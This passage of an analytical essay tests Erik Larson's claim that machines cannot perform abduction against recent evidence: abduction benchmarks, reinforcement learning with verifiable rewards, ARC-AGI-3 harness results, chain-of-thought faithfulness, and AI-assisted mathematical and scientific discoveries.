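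How the models approached these tasks is more revealing than their scores. A grader judged whether each question or test was relevant to the right answer. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the proportion of relevant actions fell from 52 per cent at the first step to 25 per cent at the last one measured, and it fell for every other model too. Some of this decline occurs because easy cases end early, leaving only the hard ones. Gemini and the Gemma models usually gave an answer within about eight turns, while others took twice as long. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) also found that 12 models differed in boldness when playing Eleusis, a card game in which players try to work out a secret rule.

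The models rarely changed their answers on AthenaBench. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, spread over four to six turns. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 attempts, the model named the same attackers at every turn, which is a fault only when the answer is wrong, but most of the first answers were wrong. Only seven attempts went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Changing answers more often did not help by itself. The smallest Qwen model changed its answer in 48 per cent of its attempts and never ended up with the right one.

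Abductive conclusions are supposed to be provisional, and the AthenaBench results suggest that these models are poor at revising them when their built-in reasoning is off. Larson cannot easily use this as evidence for his main claim, though, because he would presumably expect an inductive system to be able to revise a guess in light of new data.

### Memorised answers, automatic graders and old models

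All of AbductionBench's datasets are public, and ART has been available since 2020, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training and could then give the right explanation from memory. This makes high scores on old tests less convincing. It also strengthens the evidence from low scores, because the models failed despite this possible advantage.

Researchers can reduce the problem by generating new questions, as Elenchos does. *Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* (2025) describes KUMO, a system that continually generates new reasoning tasks in many domains. Its creators tested 23 models on 5,200 tasks and compared them with university students. Many models beat the students on the easy tasks, and reasoning models matched the students on the hard ones. KUMO tests reasoning in general, so the results don't show that the models can perform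 abduction, but they make it harder to attribute all of the models' success to memory.

Automatic grading is another source of error. In AbductionBench, the model gpt-oss-120b graded the written explanations by comparing them with a reference answer. A model can recognize that Sednit and APT28 are names for the same group of hackers, while a program that only compared the text would mark one of them wrong. The researchers checked random samples of the model's grading and improved its instructions, but they did not systematically measure the grader's accuracy. In three of the medical tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the patient or examiner. If it describes a symptom incorrectly, the model asking the questions may reach the wrong diagnosis even if its reasoning is sound.

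Most of the models in these studies are also out of date. Abe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are several generations old, and newer versions have replaced the survey's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. AbductionBench's GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash are much more recent, but OpenAI and Google have already announced stronger models. Half of the models in AbductionBench are small enough to run on a single ordinary computer, and they lower the average scores. The best score on each task is therefore a better guide to what language models can do, though it is probably still an underestimate.

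The small models help test another of Larson's claims, that more data and faster chips would make no difference. AbductionBench includes three sizes of model from each of two families, and the averages below cover their direct answers on all the tasks. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, though Google's labels E2B and E4B count only the "effective" parameters.

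| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 36.6% (E2B) | 41.4% (E4B) | 55.4% (31B) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 25.4% (2B) | 38.9% (4B) | 51.1% (27B) |

In both families, each larger model had a higher average score. The averages combine tasks where models choose an explanation with tasks where they produce one, but larger models also did better at writing diagnoses in MedCaseReasoning, where the Gemma models scored 14.7, 24.7 and 49.3 per cent, from smallest to largest. Larson could say that larger models only get better at imitating explanations, but it is no longer plausible that scale makes no difference to how often a model gives the right one. The improvement may stop before models match people, and on Cloud-OpsBench scores rose from 0 per cent to only 4 per cent for the largest Gemma model.

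## How reasoning models generate and test hypotheses

AbductionBench's interactive tasks did not settle whether a reasoning model, given time, proposes an explanation, finds a fault in it and looks for another. Reasoning models are also trained differently from the systems Larson criticised in his book, because they generate much of their own training text.

### Training on the model's own attempts

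To turn a language model into a reasoning model, a developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure for each problem:

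1. The model writes a group of attempts, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A checker gives an attempt 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program works out each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

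Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The adjustment covers the whole text of an attempt, so everything the model wrote before reaching a right answer also becomes more likely. If checking a result against the question tends to lead to right answers, the model will check more often without being told to.

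If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues point out that this happens most often with the hardest problems, where the model most needs a new approach.

Larson's objection that "the inferences have to be in the data" assumes that the data exist before learning starts. In this training, people supply the problems and the means of checking answers, but the model writes the solutions. If an attempt uses an unpublished argument and gets the right answer, the model learns from that argument. Larson could reply that a model trained on human text can only recombine what that text contains. Whether he would be right depends partly on what the model could do before this training.

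### A rule proposed and rejected

An invented puzzle shows how a model can use a chain of thought to look for an explanation. Each row has four squares, and each number stands for a colour, except 0, which is a blank square. The task is to find the rule that turns "before" into "after" and apply it to the last row.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 |
| Example 2 | 0 5 0 0 | 0 0 5 0 |
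| Example 3 | 2 7 0 0 | 0 0 7 2 |
| Question | 6 4 0 0 | ? |

A model's chain of thought might run as follows:

1. In example 1 the 3 goes from the left end to the right end. Perhaps colours slide right until they hit the edge.
2. In example 2 that would put the 5 in the last square, but it is in the third. The rule is wrong.
3. Perhaps every colour moves the same distance. But the 3 moves three squares and the 5 moves one, so that is wrong too.
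4. Perhaps the rule reverses the row. That gives the right result for all three examples.
5. The answer is 0 0 4 6.

These steps follow the order of inquiry in Peirce's later work, in which a guess leads to a prediction, which is then checked. If Larson thought machines lacked this cycle of generating and testing hypotheses, a text like this one seems to contain it.

It is also search, since the model tries candidates until one passes, and Larson thinks search is too slow to lead to abduction. He is right about a program that tries candidates in no useful order. If the only constraint is that the squares change places, a row of four has 24 possible rearrangements, but a four-by-four grid has about 21 trillion. The chain of thought above tried only three rules, all of which a person might think of. A trained model can find a good hypothesis after so few guesses if training has made good guesses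 likely, so search is compatible with abduction here. It is still an open question whether a model's guesses are good when the problem is unlike anything in its training.

### Whether the training adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning gives models no new ways to reason. They compared trained models with their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

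The measure can rank two models differently depending on k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 1 per cent, and training raises the figure for A to 90 per cent but lowers the figure for B to zero. The average scores on the two problems are then:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

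Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On problems from a 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. A small model did gain new abilities through distillation, in which it learned from a stronger model's chains of thought.

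*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92 per cent of the time. Training then has few chances to reinforce the solution, and changes that help with other problems can make it even rarer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues published the main reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, in June 2025. They said that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers reached by bad reasoning. They had another model judge each chain of thought and counted an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer were both right. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k they tried, up to 1,024.

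Luck probably explains only part of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it solved, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one sound chain of thought. Six cases is a small sample, but base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where passing a set of tests by guessing is very hard. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which a trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems.

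Wen and colleagues also proved that an answer checker can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 30 per cent of attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 20 per cent of the time. The average score is 0.41. Sound attempts tend to score above that and become more likely, while unsound ones become less likely. But the proof assumes that some attempts are already sound, so it cannot explain how a model would reach an idea that is not in any of its attempts.

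A model might still learn to combine things it can already do. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models simple functions one at a time but not their combinations, as one might teach someone to reverse a word and to delete its vowels without ever teaching them to do one after the other. The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) got a similar result, but only with models that had first mastered the separate skills.

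Other experiments had the opposite result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned from reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had seen no multi-part problems did not improve, although they could do each part. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after training, models often scored above 69 per cent on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. On problems that called for a different kind of strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. This last result is the closest to what Larson predicts, because devising a new strategy resembles what he calls creative abduction.

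Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because the result depends on the base model. If the base model already produces some complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but never combines them, the checker has nothing to reward. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that could carry out every step reliably still failed to learn the combination. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains. This would explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where *Select and Improve* found no improvement.

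The stage at which reinforcement learning starts also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when researchers applied it directly to a model partway through its initial training on text. When they trained the model on worked solutions first, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

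Cai and colleagues raised the limit with a small amount of outside help. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by half a point.

Yue and colleagues' result means that the base model could already produce solutions to hard problems, even though it had only learned to predict text and is therefore purely inductive by Larson's classification. Pass@k measures generation alone, since the checker does the selecting. A model with a high pass@256 and a low pass@1 can produce the right approach but does not reliably do so in a single attempt, and reinforcement learning mostly makes it more likely to. On this evidence, the base models already had the ability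 to generate solutions, which Larson usually treats as the part that machines lack. The result still seems to favour Larson in one respect, because it suggests that a model's abilities come from text that people wrote.

These experiments used small or medium-sized open models. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. They suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new experience.

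### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are better evidence on Larson's question, because solving their tasks requires a hypothesis that nobody has stated. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. In each task in the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce the missing half of another pair. The tasks resemble the row puzzle, but with larger grids and less obvious rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps most of the tasks used for scoring private.

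Reasoning models did badly at first on the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and treats scores below 5 per cent as noise. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly revised its own solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the theme of the year as "refinement loops", in which a program proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries again. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5 per cent.

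The third version replaces the grid pairs with small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games that come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. Because the player gets no list of possible rules, the games test generating hypotheses as well as choosing among them. People solved every game in trials, while the best model at the release in March 2026 scored 0.50 per cent.

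*Schema* (2026), which is about an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, explains that the score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 1.15, and later levels carry more weight. A machine that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25 per cent. The Decoder reported that the organisers planned to stop a machine once it had used five times as many actions as people. A machine that finished every level at that limit would still score 4 per cent, so the best model in March must have failed most of the levels.

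In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the two scores to different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to select what to write down and carried only those notes forward. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had built for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record when it grew long. The table gives Astra's scores on the hidden games at each level of reasoning effort.

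| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard figure is the one to compare with other companies' models and with the March score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports that compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol used the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the same two features helped Sol.

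Without the Provider Adapter, Astra seems to have often had to work things out again, as an investigator would if he forgot his reasoning after every experiment and had only his notes. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used about half as much text with the Provider Adapter. With that harness, it also scored 96.7 per cent with no extra reasoning, so it hardly needed to deliberate at length before each move.

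A model's score can also reflect help from the people who built its harness. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one familiar game with a harness hand-built for the purpose, and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because its features manage memory and contain no information about particular games.

Astra's efficient play is the best evidence that it did more than search. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it finished 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and it used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, and programs that try moves by brute force still do. Astra must have ruled out most of the wrong hypotheses without acting on them, though it may have considered a great many internally, which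 the score does not count. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, whereas the organisers paid human testers about $13 per game plus bonuses. Prices are a poor guide to the number of guesses, but these do not suggest that Astra needed as little effort as a person.

Larson objected that learning systems fail where the world is irregular. ARC Prize says that its games are deterministic, have fixed goals and do not capture the real world's open-endedness, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games' rules combine simple ideas about objects and space that a player already has, so no game requires a new concept of the kind Newton's theory required. Within those limits, Astra worked out rules and goals that nobody had described to it, in games withheld from it until the test. Larson's claim that the inferences must be in the data holds only if "in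 the data" covers any idea that one can build from parts found there.

### Right answers by unintended rules

A correct answer does not prove that a model found the intended rule. In the row puzzle, the right half of every "before" row is blank, so all three examples also fit the rule "copy the left half into the right half in mirror image, then blank the left half". This rule also gives the correct answer for 6 4 0 0. But for 0 4 0 6 it gives 0 0 4 0, while the intended rule, reversing the row, gives 6 0 4 0.

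Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues asked models including o3 to solve puzzles like those in ARC by producing a grid and stating the rule behind it. Some correct grids came with rules about incidental details, such as the numbers that stood for the colours, where a person would have talked about objects. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* summarises the result as models doing well by "surface-level 'shortcuts'". When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid.

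This finding weakens the case that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 means humanlike understanding. It also supports Larson's worry that training can produce a function that fits the examples but fails elsewhere. But a rule that fits every example is still a hypothesis, even if the puzzle's author had another in mind. These models lacked people's sense of which rule is more natural, so their fault was in selecting among hypotheses. ARC-AGI-3 leaves less room for such shortcuts, because a rule that works by accident on one level will probably fail when a later level combines it with others.

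### What a chain of thought reveals

Several studies suggest that a chain of thought, such as the list of steps for the row puzzle, does not necessarily show how the model found the answer, even if it appears to. The following results come from Quanta Magazine's account.

- In 2025 a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model that had trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote invalid ones and still got the right answer.
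- Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
- Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found in 2025 that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered the scores.

The training gives little reason to expect accurate chains of thought, because the checker scores only the answer. A chain of thought that misdescribes how the model reached a right answer earns the same reward as an accurate one.

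Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to matching. On this view, the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and its meaning hardly matters as long as it makes the model more likely to produce the right answer. This would fit Larson's argument, because by induction he means retrieving a suitable pattern from past text. The hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, where there was no answer to retrieve, though a model could still retrieve parts and combine them.

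Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He told Quanta that one well-known failure, reported by Apple researchers in 2025, came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. He also said that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". Other researchers agreed that results from small open models may not apply to the newest ones. But outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

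Someone can make an inference and still give an unreliable account of it. Peirce could not say how he had picked out the thief on the steamboat, and his explanation was a guess. A chain of thought can be unreliable in the same way, so it does not prove that a model tested a hypothesis as the text describes.

A model's actions are better evidence than its chain of thought. In a separate set of ARC-AGI-3 runs, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards patrolled. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs can't be used to compare Astra with people. But the code contained Astra's hypotheses about the game and produced predictions that could turn out wrong, whether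 or not Astra's chain of thought accurately reported where the ideas came from.

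## Machine discoveries in mathematics and science

People designed every ARC-AGI-3 game, so a player can be sure that it has rules that a person could find. Scientists have no such assurance, and a good scientific hypothesis may use ideas nobody has had before and may contradict what most experts believe. Larson's claim that machines cannot produce hypotheses is strongest in science. Two papers in the journal *Strategy Science*, both of which cite Peirce but not Larson, reach a similar view by looking at how language models work.

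### Beliefs that go against the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that people think by forming theories, whereas AI predicts from past data. A system that learns from data should hold each belief only as firmly as the evidence warrants. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge often starts with a "data-belief asymmetry", in which someone believes more than the evidence supports, or even something the evidence seems to contradict. The belief leads the person to work out what would have to be true for it to be right, and to run experiments that produce new data.

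Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people could not fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought human flight was impossible. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's aircraft had failed in public, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright had described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds position their wings in a turn, rather than the weights LeConte had considered. They also built a wind tunnel and found that some of the lift figures published by the German flight pioneer Otto Lilienthal were too high.

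Felin and Holweg argue that language models cannot produce new knowledge except by fluke, because they treat a claim as true or false according to how often it appears in their training text. They imagine a model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would reject Galileo's view. It would also endorse astrology. In a footnote, they allow that future systems might produce new knowledge.

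This thought experiment does not distinguish machines from people, since most people who had read those texts rejected Galileo's view too. Galileo also had new evidence. He had seen through a telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's system could not explain. A fairer test would give the model the same observations and ask what could account for them.

The flight example has a different weakness. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose it because the belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. The Wrights also had more evidence than this account suggests. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the one that killed him, so they knew that a heavier-than-air craft could carry a man.

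A person can test a hypothesis without believing it. Suppose an inventor thinks a design has a 5 per cent chance of working, a trial costs $1,000 and success would be worth $100,000. On average, a trial returns $5,000, so it is worth running even though he expects it to fail. A machine whose beliefs followed the evidence exactly could make the same choice. Peirce's schema for abduction requires only a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true, so a machine could perform abduction without believing anything against the evidence.

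### Rare ideas and likely words

Russ McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, explains why he thinks language models stay close to accepted opinion. A model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one of the likeliest, so it favours what its training text says often. McBride ranks the tasks in business strategy by how hard they are for a language model. Summaries and analogies are easy, abduction is among the harder tasks, and the hardest is producing a true idea that contradicts several established beliefs at once. For example, the first iPhone had no keyboard and no removable battery, both of which the industry thought essential, and Einstein's special relativity rejected absolute time and the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. McBride argues that a model trained on the texts of the time would have come up with neither, and that with their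 present architecture language models "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

A user could tell the model to reject an accepted theory. McBride replies that the user would first have to know which theory to reject and how.

Unlikely ideas don't require unlikely words, though his argument treats them as if they did. Every long text is unlikely as a whole. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is 0.9^1000, or roughly 1 in 10^46. Each step of a new argument can be likely given the ones before, so an unpopular conclusion may be the most likely next sentence by the end. Reinforcement learning also rewards right answers whether or not they are common.

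McBride cites evidence that frequency matters, from a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues of a simple code that replaces each letter with one further along the alphabet. Language models could handle a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, but failed with shifts of 2 and 8. Those models did not reliably apply a simple rule, which is a serious fault but a different one from being unable to reach an unusual conclusion. The examples of Einstein and the iPhone are thought experiments, though researchers could test the first by training a model only on texts from before 1905.

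### The unit distance problem

McBride's paper appeared online on 19 March 2026. Two months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that most mathematicians believed. The conjecture concerns a question the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

One arrangement is a large square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart. Each point away from the edge is one unit from four others, and each pair contains two points, so there are about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are separated by five steps along a row or column, or by three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge now has 12 others one unit away, so there are about 6*n* pairs.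 With a spacing of 1/65 of a unit, there are 36 such points and about 18*n* pairs, provided the grid is large enough.

By choosing the spacing to suit *n*, Erdős obtained at least *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement also approaches 1. Mathematicians had proved only that the number of pairs is at most a constant times *n*^(4/3), which did not settle the conjecture. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. This disproves the conjecture, because the exponent for those values of *n* is always at least *δ* above 1.

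OpenAI's announcement, *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model. Nine outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and Daniel Litt, checked it and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). One of them, who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem, calls the solution "an outstanding achievement". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Litt as saying it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Mathematicians soon built on the proof. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites a paper by Will Sawin, another of the nine, that gives an explicit lower bound, and one by Emmerich on how to improve such bounds.

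The model had to find the arrangement without a list of candidates to choose from, but it did not have to think of the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong, because he had supplied the question and there were only two possible answers. The result is a problem for both *Strategy Science* papers because mathematicians had long believed the conjecture, and a system that could only restate the prevailing view should not have disproved it. McBride could reply that the result overturned a single belief, which everyone knew was unproven, while Einstein overturned several that physicists considered established.

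It is less clear how the model found the arrangement. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A second system offers a little more evidence. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that worked on the same problem. Over 15 rounds the agents recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and they produced a 22-page draft built on the same central idea from number theory. The researchers ran the experiment after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew the conjecture was false, and they do not say that anyone has verified the draft. Still, if two systems reached the same idea independently, it was probably not the kind of fluke that Felin and Holweg had in mind.

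*OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes a later comment by Gowers that the most notable results language models have proved tend to be examples or counterexamples. The unit distance proof fits this pattern because it constructs sets of points. Finding an example can be very hard even when it requires no new concept, and this one came from applying existing number theory to geometry. McBride borrows the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas and changing the rules so that new ideas become possible. The proof looks like an exceptionally good combination of familiar ideas. Larson can therefore still say that no machine has matched the creative abduction behind Newton's theory of gravity.

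### From one problem to hundreds

One famous success does not show how often models fail. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has a collection of 68 open problems called the FrontierMath Erdős set. In a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. Solving two is impressive, because mathematicians had not solved them. But with the same budget, Astra would probably fail on a problem picked at random from the set.

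In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, for a special class called CM abelian varieties. Many come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 14 years to check all 722, so it matters how many a computer can check.

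Other researchers are already using OpenAI's mathematics. In a preprint dated 23 September 2026, OpenAI claims that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ in colour. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) applies the preprint's method to another of Erdős's problems, which is to find how many of any *n* points one can always choose so that no two are exactly one unit apart. According to the acknowledgements, the observation that the method also works for a single colour came from work with Claude, as did the write-up and the Lean proof, and GPT audited the manuscript. Mathematicians often make progress by finding a further use for a method, and a machine seems to have had a large part in finding this one.

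Some of OpenAI's claims are also attracting outside scrutiny. *Avoiding Distances* (2026) cites Lima's preprint *Limits and constants of OpenAI's claimed ETH refutation*. ETH presumably stands for the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how long certain hard problems take to solve.

### What a proof settles

A proof is a deduction, so anyone can check it step by step, no matter who or what wrote it. A mathematician can accept the unit distance result and still think the model understood none of it. Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so people have to confirm that a formal statement means what they intended.

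No check of this kind exists for a hypothesis about the world. Suppose biologists find that bacteria survive a certain virus only if they carry a particular gene. The gene might make an enzyme that cuts up the virus's DNA, or it might change the cell's surface so that the virus cannot attach. Either hypothesis would explain the survival, and even careful checking of the reasoning would not show which is right. The biologists have to measure whether the virus's DNA gets into the cells. If it gets in and then disappears, the first hypothesis looks better, but some mechanism nobody has thought of might be destroying the DNA instead.

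This difference affects how models learn and how people judge them. A computer can check thousands of attempts at a mathematical problem in a day, whereas one experiment on bacteria may take weeks. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati links the models' steady progress in mathematics and programming to the ease of verifying answers in those fields. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain observations in biology.

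These results may bear on abduction, although Larson might object that mathematics is deduction and so has nothing to do with it. Larson himself stresses, in criticising rule-based AI, that deduction does not show which consequences are worth pursuing. Peirce called a proof "theorematic" when it depends on a construction that the premises do not mention. Someone has to find that construction first, and in the unit distance problem the model found it.

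### An enzyme and two research questions

The best-known scientific success of AI is probably AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Felin and Holweg do not count it as forming hypotheses, because people decided what it should predict and what counted as a good prediction. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's shape without explaining why some puzzling event occurred. A better test of Larson's claim would be a case where a model proposed a mechanism that biologists had not considered.

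Anthropic appeared to have an example of machine discovery in September 2026, when Reuters reported the company's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But the *New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Whether this counts against Larson depends on what the group shared with Claude. If its findings included the explanation, Claude may only have repeated it, and Larson's remark that "the inferences have to be in the data" would be literally true of this case. If the group shared only observations, Claude might have supplied the explanation itself. Such help would not affect the validity of a mathematical proof, but it matters here because the dispute is about who had the idea. Dated records of what the group told Claude and what Claude proposed in reply could settle this.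 Until such records are available, the discovery may be real, but it is poor evidence that a machine came up with the hypothesis.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two unpublished papers, so a model could not have read the answers, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

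The study covered only two questions, and the judges may have favored their own approach. But they knew the subject better than anyone else, and the agents completed the programming, so their failure is hard to attribute to that. AI research is itself an experimental science, in which people guess why a system behaves as it does and then run tests. The study suggests that in mid-2026 agents could carry out such tests but could not yet reliably turn an open question into a result that experts would accept. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the same experiment might now go differently.

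### Who decides what needs explaining

The cases differ in who came up with the answer and how it could be checked, but people chose the subject in all of them.

| | Who chose the question | Who proposed the answer | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | Paul Erdős | An OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians |
| FrontierMath Erdős set | Mathematicians | GPT-6 Astra, for two of 68 | A proof can settle it |
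| AlphaFold | Biologists | AlphaFold | Laboratory measurements |
| Enzyme system | The Copenhagen group, by its own account | Disputed | Experiments can test the mechanism, but not who thought of it |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The authors of two papers | Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 | The same authors |

Felin and Holweg consider formulating a problem a higher form of intelligence than solving one. The Wright brothers succeeded partly because they asked how a bird controls its wings, while others asked how much it weighs. Abduction can start only after somebody notices that an observation is surprising, and LeConte saw nothing in birds that called for further explanation.

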